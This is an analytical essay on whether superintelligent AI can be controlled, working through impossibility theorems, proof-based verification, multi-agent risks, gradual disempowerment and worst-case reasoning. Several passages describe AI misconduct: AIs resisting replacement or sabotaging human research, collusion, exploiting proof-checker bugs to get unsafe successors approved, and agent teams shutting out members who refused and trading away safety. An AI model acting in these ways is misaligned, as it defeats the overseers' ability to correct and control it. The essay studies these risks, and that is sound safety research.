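Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes. In Yampolskiy's example, a car under implicit control stops on the shoulder of the road, while a car under aligned control drives on to a rest stop. He covers both in a few sentences, describing them as compromises that trade control against safety and guarantee neither. A diagram shows control falling and autonomy rising as a system becomes more capable, but he gives no data or equations for the curves.

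He also equates more autonomy with less safety, which his own example contradicts. The car that waits until it reaches the shoulder has more autonomy than the car that stops in the middle of the highway, and it is also safer.

When von Wendt and Ellen posted a summary of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Yampolskiy had looked at two extreme points in a many-dimensional space and dismissed the rest without support. The objection is correct. Engineers trade the strength of a bridge against its cost and still build bridges that are strong enough and affordable. To prove that control is impossible, Yampolskiy would have to say how much safety and how much control people need, then show that every design provides too little of one or the other. This is easy to show if people need 100 percent of both, but he has not shown it for anything less. He even allows that a system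 that balances the two could be very beneficial and pose only a limited risk.

Another reader, Linda Linsefors, thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of the paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields. Many of these results are proven theorems. Yampolskiy argues that controlling a superintelligence would require solving problems that the theorems show to be unsolvable. His case depends on whether control really requires solving those problems.

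### Regulators that are never perfect

Some of the theorems come from the study of how one system can regulate another. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model it. Under Ashby's related law of requisite variety, a regulator needs a wide enough range of responses to match the disturbances it faces. For example, a doctor with only one drug can't cure two diseases that need different drugs.

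Ashby also showed that a regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect. A thermostat registers a cold night only because the room has started to cool. If it kept the temperature exactly constant, it would receive no information about the weather and could not respond to it. But this result does not rule out regulation that is good enough, and thermostats keep houses comfortable without any model of the weather.

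A hostile superintelligence would be much harder to regulate than the temperature of a room, because it would look for disturbances that its overseers had no response to. This is a strong reason to worry, but it depends on the system being hostile. Ashby compared his law to the conservation of energy, which ruled out perpetual motion but proved very valuable to engineers.

### No test works for every program

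The best-known impossibility arguments come from the theory of computation. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about what programs do, as opposed to features of their code such as its length. If some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. "Never harms a human" would be such a property if someone could define it precisely.

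*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea with an AI built to fool a checker. Suppose a checker could always tell whether an AI was aligned. Someone could then write an AI that runs the checker on its own code, misbehaves if the verdict is "aligned" and behaves well if the verdict is "misaligned". The checker would be wrong in both cases, so no checker can always be right.

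Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this kind of reasoning to superintelligence. Their proof starts from Alan Turing's halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can decide this for every program and every input. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues goes like this:

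1. Suppose there is a program Harm(R, D) that always finishes and always answers correctly whether program R will harm humans when it receives input D.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone, and then runs a routine that harms humans.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful routine only if T stops. So HaltHarm harms humans if T stops on I, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
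4. Anyone could therefore find out whether T stops on I by using Harm to check HaltHarm.
5. By Turing's theorem, no program can provide this answer for every T and I. So Harm can't exist.

This proof is valid, but it does not depend on intelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, can receive any program as part of its input, and has at least one way of harming humans. The result then applies even to a single machine whose code never changes, because no test can decide for every input whether that machine will do harm. They define containment as stopping the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it act otherwise, and conclude that no program can do this in every case.

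Real computers have limited memory, so a large enough computer could check everything a smaller one might do, but Melo and colleagues argue that this is useless in practice. A computer with one megabit of memory, far less than a phone has, can be in 2^1,000,000 different states. Its checker would have to be vastly larger than the computer, and people would need a still larger computer to check the checker.

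A better objection is that overseers don't need an answer for every program. In its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) points out that no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Likewise, engineers only have to reason about the programs they write. CSER also questions the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program step by step, but people normally choose programs that serve a purpose, and designers could build an AI that never runs arbitrary code. CSER concedes that the effects of a complex program may still be very hard to predict in practice.

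A system that can run any program also can't necessarily take every action. For example, it can't print a page if it has no printer. If every action has to pass through a small gate, people may be able to prove something about the gate without predicting the computation behind it.

Alfonseca and colleagues give another example of how hard such checks can be. A "busy beaver" is a simple machine that writes the most symbols before stopping, among machines with the same number of internal states. No general method can identify all busy beavers. In 2021, even the five-state case was unsettled because mathematicians had been unable to prove whether about 40 of those machines ever stop. An online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. People can therefore solve particular cases of a problem that has no general solution, but larger machines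 may need new ideas. Overseers of a self-improving AI might face a similar difficulty if each generation required a new kind of proof.

Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues make a more recent argument of this type in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026). They use the halting problem to argue that perfect alignment and full control are impossible for sufficiently general AI, but think some "soft controllability" remains. They propose letting many AI agents with different aims keep one another in check. In ten debates on ethical topics, they found that openly available models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones when other participants provoked them. Opinions in a debate are weak evidence about whether rival superintelligences would protect people, and Yampolskiy expects several AIs to be harder to make safe than one.

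### Building only what comes with a proof

Rice's theorem rules out a test that gives a correct answer for every program, but it allows a test that sometimes rejects safe programs. Suppose people ran an AI only if it came with a valid proof that it is safe. They would not need to find out whether HaltHarm is harmless, because they would refuse to run it unless someone proved that T runs forever. They would reject some safe programs, but this would matter little as long as enough useful programs came with proofs.

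Melo and colleagues recommend building AI from a few basic operations that provably have the desired property, combined only in ways that preserve it. This produces an unlimited number of systems with the property, without anyone having to test an arbitrary program. They present this as support for Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's argument that provably safe systems are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence.

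They also want a guarantee that every system will halt. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so it always halts, and in principle someone could check its answer to every possible input. But an input of L bits has 2^L possible values. A message of only 100 characters, at 8 bits each, has 2^800 possible values, which is more than 10^240, so nobody could check them all.

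A filter is more practical. Let J(i, o) be a judge function that returns true if output o is an acceptable response to input i. The system calculates its output and then runs the judge on it. If the judge returns false, the system gives a stock answer that the judge is known to accept. The whole system then satisfies J for every input, whatever the network inside it has learned.

The guarantee can fail if the network runs in a loop, as it does in AI agents. An agent may call the network again and again without ever producing a final output for the judge. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent to stop after a fixed number of steps. Alternatively, the designer could give the agent a utility function such as

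U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t),

where R(s) is the reward for reaching state s and C(t) is a cost that keeps growing with time t until it exceeds any possible reward. The agent would then do best by stopping eventually. They compare this limit to biological mortality.

Limiting how long each version runs would not be enough for an AI that builds successors. Each version could start the next before stopping on schedule, and the chain would continue forever, so the limit would have to cover the whole chain. A system that accepts only successors it can prove safe may also face the Löbian obstacle.

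The main difficulty is defining the judge. If J is a model trained on human ratings, a superintelligence might find outputs that J wrongly accepts, much as the AI in Christiano's example found plans that produced convincing fake videos. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a suitable judge. They also make clear that a guarantee of halting only lets a program check alignment in principle, and doesn't make an AI aligned.

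A correct proof that an AI is safe covers only that AI. Yampolskiy reproduces an argument that the control problem has no solution if it includes every AI in the world. Someone could take a provably safe AI, remove whatever makes it safe, and distribute the altered version so widely that nobody could recall it. Someone else might independently build an unsafe AI that was as capable. Proofs about the original AI wouldn't prevent either of these. This doesn't make the problem unsolvable, because good security might keep people from copying the AI, and laws or international agreements might keep them from building an unsafe one.

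### What proofs can now establish

Alfonseca and colleagues dismissed formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check programs, as a way to contain a superintelligence. They wrote that it was available only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those for train scheduling. Formal verification can now be applied much more widely. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such work used to take experts years. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

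The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs and watching for crashes. These tests can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none, because they try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Claude turned such tests into proofs that cover every input up to a certain size. It also found bugs that had gone undetected for years, and had to fix some of them before it could complete a proof.

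According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs will exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Since 64 megabytes is about 512 million bits, there are about 2^512,000,000 possible inputs. Checking them one by one is even less feasible than checking every 100-character message, but a proof can cover them all.

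Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, reports that the proofs run to 180 million lines. That is more than anyone could read, but people don't need to read them. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann explains in *Prediction* (2025) that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because a proof checker will reject any invalid proof and make the AI try again. The checker is a small program that people can verify separately. Engels and colleagues recommended looking for forms of oversight that favor the overseer. Proof checking is a good candidate, because a smarter AI may find better proofs but can't make a sound checker accept an invalid one.

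The checker does have to be sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, September 2026) described a flaw in Lean, a widely used proof checker. Lean can evaluate an expression in two ways, and Trail of Bits, a security firm, found a case in which they gave different results. One method evaluated a piece of text as empty and the other as not empty. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the firm could "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The theorem is true, but this proof was invalid. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory problem behind the flaw about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining discrepancy within five days.

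The people who found that bug reported it, and it was fixed quickly. A hostile superintelligence might find such a bug and use it to get an unsafe successor approved. People could reduce this risk by requiring several independently written checkers to accept every proof, since the same trick would probably not work on all of them.

A sound checker establishes only the property people have written down. "Memory-safe" means, roughly, that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to use. The rules of the programming language and the processor define what counts as a violation, so a proof doesn't need to mention anything outside the computer. Even then, Claude's proofs apply to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system, and a real machine might differ from it.

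A definition of "safe for humanity" would have to cover the world outside the computer. If an AI recommended a vaccine that would save a million people and seriously harm ten, someone would have to decide whether the recommendation counts as harm, and predict how doctors, patients and governments would react to it. A program with no memory errors can still print ruinous advice. For a neural network, nobody even knows how to express "intends no harm" as a statement about its billions of parameters.

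Proofs of narrower properties could still make capability control more reliable. Engineers might prove, for example, that an AI can't change the software that monitors it, or that a shutdown command always stops the computer the AI runs on. But these proofs would not stop an AI from persuading people never to give the command.

### Certainty or low risk

In the interview that *Why They Disagree* analyses, Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that such control would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more. He says verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially if the software modifies itself. Such a system could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where guarantees about the original software would no longer hold.

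The same study compares his reasoning with that of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks the catastrophic risks are manageable. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually and people to find countermeasures, as they have for earlier technologies. If an AI tries to manipulate someone, for example, that person's own AI assistant could block the attempt like a spam filter. Both men consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures.

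The comparison with perpetual motion is misleading because a perpetual motion machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, while no known law forbids safe software. The long history of bugs in complex programs shows that safe software is very hard to write. But a superintelligence could have many bugs without causing a catastrophe, so its makers may not need perfect code.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods exist for problems with no exact solution. In the best case, they write, people would have to live with an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They point out that people use phones even though nobody has proved that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, but they doubt that the same confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Still, most of Yampolskiy's critics would accept an error rate of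 one in a trillion, though he would not.

His demand for certainty is more reasonable than it sounds if control has to last forever, because any fixed yearly risk, like a fixed failure rate per generation, eventually adds up to almost certain failure. But if the yearly risk starts at 1 in 1,000 and halves every century, the chance of never losing control is about 82 percent. Permanent control is therefore likely even if the risk never reaches zero, as long as the risk starts low and falls fast enough for the total to stay small.

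In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky noticed that he had been using the word "impossible" in two senses: someone has proved from stated axioms that a thing can't be done, or the speaker can't see any way to do it. He had called building a friendly AI impossible only in the second sense. Yampolskiy wants to establish impossibility in the first sense. The theorems he cites do this for universal safety tests and perfect regulation, but for control with a low risk of failure, he and others have shown only that nobody yet sees how to achieve it.

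Yudkowsky has also described what an impossibility proof for a self-improving AI would have to establish. It would have to show either that an AI can't keep its way of making decisions stable through many rounds of self-modification, or that its makers can't tie those decisions to the results they want. In both cases, the proof would have to rule out success with a low total risk of failure, not just with certainty. None of the arguments above does this. Such a proof would have to cover every possible design, so a single working design would refute it.

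Yampolskiy replies that the burden of proof lies with anyone who claims the problem can be solved, and that nobody has a control method known to work for superintelligence. He is right in the case of a company that wants to build a superintelligence, because the company needs evidence that its own design is safe. Gaps in the impossibility proofs don't provide that evidence.

According to a summary by von Wendt and Ellen, he also concludes from his results that more safety research is needed, because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, even if they never make it completely safe. This is hard to reconcile with his view that partial safety is no safety when human existence is at stake. If more effort does reduce the risk, then it matters how low the risk can go, and his proofs don't address that.

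Christiano, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, doesn't think the current lack of a solution is strong evidence that none exists. He adds that a proof of impossibility would be useful, because nobody wants to build an unaligned AI and it could help everyone agree not to build dangerous ones.

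## Is this really the hardest case?

Nobody has shown that a self-improving superintelligence is the hardest case to control, and there may be no single hardest case. It is probably harder than the cases Yampolskiy ranks below it, but other dangers, including some he names, may be worse in at least one respect. An AI able to improve itself might choose not to, and people who discuss the case often mean quite different machines by it.

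### What "harder" could mean

A problem may be harder because solving it takes more work, because people get fewer tries, because failure does more harm, or because the designer can safely assume less. A problem can be hard in some of these ways and not others. Fermat's Last Theorem took mathematicians more than 350 years to prove, but a failed proof did no harm and anyone could try again. Defusing a bomb may take ten minutes, but the person doing it gets only one try.

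The four meanings of "hardest" agree fairly well within Yampolskiy's ranking. A superintelligence that improves itself takes more work to control than one that stays the same, and overseers can assume less about it. A failure could be equally final and harmful in both cases.

But this ranking is based only on how capable a machine is and whether it changes. It leaves out how many machines there are, what their makers want and how bad a failure could be. A case that differs in one of these ways may be harder in one sense and easier in another. Identifying the hardest case then requires deciding which sense matters most.

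If another case is harder, some of what Yampolskiy infers from his choice still holds. Suppose that controlling a self-improving superintelligence takes fifty years of research and the harder case takes eighty. Fifty years is still a lower bound on the whole problem, though too low to plan by. But his claim that whoever can control a self-improving superintelligence can handle the other cases would not extend to the harder one.

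### Several superintelligences at once

Yampolskiy expects several superintelligences to be harder to make safe than one, but he sees no need to analyse a world with many if people can't control even one. This shortcut works for an argument that control is impossible, but not for an argument that it is possible, because a method that controls one system might fail with several.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) describes three ways this could happen. AIs with the same goal may fail to coordinate, AIs with different goals may come into conflict, and AIs that people want to compete may collude instead. Two superintelligences could each be perfectly aligned with their own government and still fight a war, if the governments' interests conflict.

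Even AIs that work for the same client can behave worse together than alone. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve tasks to single AI agents and to teams built from the same model. Ten of the tasks asked for business proposals in situations where real companies had got into trouble with US regulators. On average, the teams' work scored higher on business value and lower on ethics. When some agents refused to take part, the others stopped emailing them and finished the proposal without them.

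Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one task, the AI had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. That was impossible, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget covered treatment for only 14.

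A single agent running Anthropic's Mythos Preview mostly favored safety. With a team of nine such agents, the share of cases caught fell by about 59 percentage points. The drop was only about 1 and 5 points for the two least capable models. But on another task Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agents and teams, so a model's ability doesn't predict how a team of copies will behave. Agents in teams tended to keep to their own part of the work and to ignore or explain away dangers outside it. The teams became about as safe as single agents when one member took charge of the whole program's safety and the manager wrote down what safety required.

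*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that no study of this kind has established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. The remedy, appointing a safety lead, was also fairly simple, but it depended on one developer organizing the whole team, and nobody could appoint a safety lead for superintelligences that belong to rival states.

Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about the future of AI, takes the opposite view in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He argues that collusion becomes harder as AIs become more numerous and diverse, especially if some have to audit or compete with the rest. Critics reply that systems much smarter than their overseers would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain. The disagreement is partly about who is in charge. Drexler assumes overseers who choose the AIs and assign their roles, whereas Yampolskiy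 worries about a world where several superintelligences exist whether or not anyone planned it.

### Malice, suffering and the unforeseen

Five years before he ranked the self-improving superintelligence as hardest, Yampolskiy (2015) chose a different case, an AI made malevolent on purpose. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* sorts dangerous systems by when they become dangerous and by whether the cause is someone's intention, a mistake, the environment or the system's own changes to itself. Yampolskiy concluded that the deliberately malevolent AI is the "most difficult to defend against", because its maker can build in every other fault as well, including dangerous self-improvement.

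A malicious person may not even need to build the system. In one of Yampolskiy's examples, a hacker changes a plus to a minus in the formula that an AI meant to cure cancer uses to measure success, and the AI starts trying to cause as much cancer as possible. Better methods of motivation selection would not help if the maker wants the AI to do harm. Everyone else would have to rely on law, security and their own defenses.

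The malicious case is harder in this sense, because nobody can assume that the maker is trying to make the system safe. But a malicious AI might obey its maker perfectly, in which case the maker would have solved the control problem and everyone else would be worse off. Protecting people from such a maker is largely a problem of security and politics, and it would remain even if control were easy.

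The rival cases can also be combined. A malicious superintelligence that improves itself is at least as hard to stop as one that doesn't, and several of them may be harder still. Yudkowsky admitted that a designer can keep adding cautious assumptions like his own until the problem becomes impossible. A worst case is therefore useful only if it is reasonably likely.

In his 2020 paper, Yampolskiy mentions that people usually treat extinction as the worst possible outcome, although a future full of suffering might be worse. Preventing such a future may take no more work than preventing extinction, since the same machine might bring about either outcome, but the risk has to be smaller. If people would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, they should accept only a one-in-100-million chance of something a hundred times as bad.

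The possibility of suffering may also change which design is safest. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has no particular reason to make anyone suffer, but an AI with a detailed understanding of human welfare might do far more harm than the paperclip maker if someone flipped the sign in its goal.

Yampolskiy also warns of dangers that nobody has thought of. Designers usually deal with these by adding a safety margin, but a margin against one danger may be useless against another. A bridge built to carry tanks can still fall in an earthquake if its engineer never considered earthquakes.

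### Losing influence without a runaway system

People could also lose control without any AI seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states serve people partly because they depend on people. About 60 percent of US output goes to workers, which gives them money to spend and businesses a reason to please them. Governments need taxpayers, and a ruler can't oppress a country if the soldiers refuse to help.

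These incentives would weaken if AI did most of the work. A government that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as already happens in states that rely on natural resources. Attempts to fix one part of the problem could make another worse. For example, if the government supported everyone who had lost their job to AI, those people would depend on it for their income when it no longer needed their taxes.

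All this could happen while every AI did exactly what its owner asked. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think preserving human influence may be harder than preventing AI from pursuing harmful goals, and they know of no plausible plan for preserving it. Their scenario doesn't require a sudden jump in ability or a self-improving system.

People would get more than one try at preventing a gradual loss of control, since it might take decades and they could change course at every election. But they might not notice when a try had failed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the process as having no single AI behind it and no single defining event, so there may be nothing to set off a tripwire.

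Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out conflict and organized resistance, which can slow a technology or change its direction. People also react to what they expect. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will, and people who expect to lose their livelihoods may fight back long before that happens. Jedlička isn't entirely reassured by this, because the conflict could be very disruptive too.

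He is probably right that people would resist gradually losing power, but their chances of success would depend on when they resisted. A strike works only while employers need workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run police and surveillance to make later protests much less effective.

### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

Yampolskiy also assumes that people will eventually have to face the hardest case. They might not have to, because an AI that could build a smarter successor might decline to, for fear that the successor would be a danger to it.

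The economist Joshua Gans turned this idea into a formal model. Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, imagines a world in which the strong can take everything from the weak. An agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if three conditions hold:

1. The AI's interests differ from the agent's.
2. The AI wants more resources than the agent and everyone no stronger than the agent have between them.
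3. The AI is stronger than the agent.

The agent can be a person or another AI. Gans considers an AI that wants only to make paperclips and starts with no power to seize anything. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would spend everything it could get on more power, including the paperclip AI's own resources. The paperclip AI would end up making no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It gets what it needs through trade, and people are no worse off.

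The paperclip AI might try to avoid the problem by telling the specialist to hand over its gains and then stop. Gans doubts that this would work, because the specialist could never be certain that it had finished and would keep some resources in case it was still needed. He is less sure about an AI that could improve itself directly and still hold its later self to its original goals, and he accepts that such an AI could gain power and take everything.

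His model also allows an AI to become smarter. The paperclip AI switches on specialists in research because Gans assumes that they can't seize anything. A superintelligence that was very good at research could probably find ways to gain power, for example by discovering flaws in other people's software.

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion without these assumptions. He imagines an AI whose makers rewarded it for producing paperclips, and which came to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same reward, but the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The first AI would see the successor as a powerful rival with no use for bending, even though the makers would see an improvement. Like present AI models, the first AI has no separate copy of its real goal to pass on.

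According to Salib, an AI's behavior depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order in which the abilities arrive | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the risk, then gains the other two in either order | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Can improve itself, then sees the risk, then can align | Improves for a while, then stops until it can align | Moderate |
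| Can improve itself, then can align, then sees the risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Can align a successor before it gains the other two | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

He thinks an AI will most likely see the risk first, then learn to improve itself, and finally learn to align a successor. Most people can understand the risk, few can build better AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicted that progress would level off at about human ability, "at least if the AIs have any say". So far they have had little say, since people direct the work at AI companies. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

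Salib expects that if alignment is easy enough for an AI to solve early, people will solve it soon too. But he concedes that people might push AI beyond human ability on their own. Such an AI would probably solve alignment before people did, and could then build successors that shared its goals rather than people's. His argument is therefore least reassuring about this case, which is the hardest one.

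When Salib posted a shorter version on the Alignment Forum, readers suggested safer ways for an AI to improve itself. It could move to faster processors, or make temporary copies of itself that it deletes after each task. It could also change itself in small steps and keep backups. Salib answered that an AI whose goals had shifted would not want to restore the backup. Safer changes would probably also bring smaller gains, Salib added, but many small gains could still add up to a large one.

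An AI under pressure might accept the risk anyway. Let w be its chance of achieving its goals if it stays as it is, b the chance if it builds a successor that shares them, and q the chance that the successor does share them. If a successor with other goals would be worthless to it, the AI does better by going ahead when

q × b > w.

Suppose b is 0.9. An AI that feels secure, with w at 0.6, should wait unless it is at least two-thirds sure of its successor. For an AI that expects its makers to replace it next month, w might be only 0.05, and it should go ahead if q is above about 6 percent. Competition from other AIs would have the same effect.

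Salib hopes that AIs could avoid an arms race by showing one another their code. They might even sabotage human research to prevent anyone from building a stronger AI. This could save people from the hardest case, but people would already have lost control of the AIs that were sabotaging their research.

### Three pictures of the same case

In October 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group at an event held by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group had to list the conditions under which starting recursive self-improvement would make sense. Some members wanted people to fix security holes first, while others wanted a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI. One condition was that the AI must not take over most of the universe with space probes. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) suggests that the members disagreed so widely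 because they were imagining three different levels of outcome, assuming the process didn't fizzle out.

| Level | What the AI does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hacks systems and proves theorems far better than today's AI, but stays mostly in the digital world | Better cybersecurity, including for automated laboratories |
| 2 | Runs factories and robots, and reasons in terms people can understand | Limits on what it may build, and people who check its plans |
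| 3 | Understands the world in ways people can't grasp | Getting its aims right before it starts |

Conitzer proposes only the safeguards for level 1; the others follow from his descriptions. At level 3, for example, checking plans would achieve little. He compares people to a dog whose owner asks whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk, but it can't give a useful opinion about the move, and even afterwards it would hardly understand what had happened.

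He finds the same differences in published work. In its essay on AI that builds itself, Anthropic expects elections and long-term drug studies to take as long as ever, which he reads as level 1 or perhaps 2. A 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares has hints of level 3, because the AI in its story comes to think in concepts that its makers' monitoring can't recognize. In 2015, Yampolskiy also imagined something like level 3, a system as unable to communicate with people as people are with bacteria.

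Whether this is the hardest case depends heavily on the level. An AI that stayed at level 1 might be easier to deal with than a malicious one or a slow loss of human influence. At level 3, it is difficult to think of a harder case, except perhaps several such systems at once.

Some people doubt that level 3 is possible because they think humans can understand anything given enough time. Conitzer is not sure, and imagines an alien that can calculate the result of any experiment in ordinary mechanics but has no feeling for the subject, and so never thinks of the wheel. He also points out that an AI far beyond human understanding might not act in the physical world itself. It could give people plans for a device, and they might build it without knowing what it does. Neither better cybersecurity nor limits on robots would prevent that.

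## If the hardest case were solved, would the easier cases be solved too?

Solving the hardest case would not necessarily solve the easier ones. A solution to the hardest case works in any easier case that satisfies all its assumptions. Many safeguards against a very powerful system would therefore work on a weaker one, but a method that relies on the AI's own intelligence may fail. A solution could also cost too much for everyday AI, arrive after weaker systems had done harm, or leave out dangers from malicious people or from many AIs together. If the hardest case is unsolvable, the easier ones may still be solvable.

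### Two readings of the claim

Yampolskiy's transfer claim is that people who can control a self-improving superintelligence can also control a superintelligence that doesn't improve itself, an AI at about human level, and narrow AI. This could mean that whatever method controls the self-improving superintelligence would also work on the other systems, or that anyone able to solve the hardest case would also be able to find solutions to the rest.

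It is more plausible that people who solved the hardest case could also solve the easier ones than that their method would work for every case. A surgeon who can transplant a heart can probably learn to set a broken arm, but the transplant does nothing for the arm. Similarly, if only the people's skill carried over, somebody would still have to work on the easier cases. A solution to the hardest case would be much more valuable if the same method also solved the easier ones, because they would then need no separate work.

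### Why a method might carry over

Cryptography is the best precedent for solving the hardest case first. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris describes researchers who wanted people to be able to communicate privately and assumed that an eavesdropper reads every message. This assumption is usually false, but it gave them a simple problem. They would either find a method that also works when the eavesdropper reads fewer messages, or learn that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers out.

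The method they found, public-key cryptography, works roughly like handing out open padlocks and keeping the only key. Anyone can lock a box but only the owner of the key can open it, so a spy who sees every locked box can't learn what is inside. The method works just as well when there is no spy. Shlegeris adds that a method designed for a milder threat may fail against a worse one.

AI safety researchers sometimes reason in the same way. They may develop a training method that assumes they have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. The method still works if they turn out to have such tools. Shlegeris distinguishes this from other reasons to study bad scenarios, such as the hope that extra effort will make the most difference there. Those may be good reasons, but they don't imply that a solution will also work in easier scenarios.

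Yudkowsky's omnipotence test applies worst-case reasoning to an AI's knowledge and power. Designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. It should then either remain aligned or fail safely. If it would do something terrible instead, only ignorance or weakness is holding it back, and Yudkowsky thinks the designers should treat this as a bug. He compares it to a program that would make a rocket's engines explode if four planets lined up. NASA's engineers would conclude that the program handled some general case incorrectly and fix it, even if the planets weren't due to line up for a hundred years.

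A design that passes this test doesn't depend on any upper limit to what the AI knows or can do. That removes one common reason for a safeguard to fail, but the test doesn't check whether the design depends on the AI having some minimum level of knowledge or ability. An AI that knows everything knows which drug will cure a patient, but one with the same good intentions and confidence and only a medical student's knowledge might poison the patient. Designers who want their solution to work in easier cases also have to ask what would happen if the AI were much less capable than they expected.

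### The condition for transfer

Suppose that a solution consists of a method M and a list of assumptions A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, and that someone has proved that M keeps an AI under control whenever all the assumptions hold. Then for any easier case E,

if E satisfies A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ, then M works in E.

A proof that a control method works for the hardest case also applies to an easier case if that case satisfies the proof's assumptions, regardless of how hard it is. If the easier case violates an assumption, the method may still work, but the proof doesn't show that it does. Ranking the cases by difficulty is therefore not enough to establish that a solution would transfer, although Yampolskiy infers this from the ranking alone.

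Some computer scheduling systems handle the apparent worst case but fail in an easier one. In *Revisiting the Schedule Graph Generation for the Exact and Sustainable Analysis*, Vlk, Jaroš and Hanzálek (2024) describe an example with three tasks that share one processor. Whenever the processor is free, it starts the waiting task with the earliest deadline, and it can't interrupt a task that has started.

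- Task A arrives between time 2 and time 5, takes 5 to 7 units of time, and has to finish by 16.
- Task B arrives at 1, takes 2 to 4 units, and has to finish by 8. It returns at 11.
- Task C takes 1 unit. It arrives at 0 and again every 5 units, and has to finish each time before its next arrival.

In the apparent worst case, A arrives at time 5 and every task takes as long as it can. The processor meets every deadline. Suppose instead that A arrives at time 2, which leaves more time to finish it, and that B's first run takes only 2 units.

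| Time | Apparent worst case | Easier case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | C | C |
| 1 to 3 | B | B |
| 3 to 5 | B | A |
| 5 to 6 | C | A |
| 6 to 10 | A | A |
| 10 to 11 | A | C, which was due at 10 |

In the easier case, B finishes early, so the processor starts A at 3 and is still running it when C returns at 5. It would have met every deadline if it had stayed idle for two units. Vlk and colleagues call a method of checking schedules "sustainable" if every system it approves meets its deadlines in all possible scenarios, not just the worst one. Applying a solution for the hardest case to weaker systems would require a similar guarantee.

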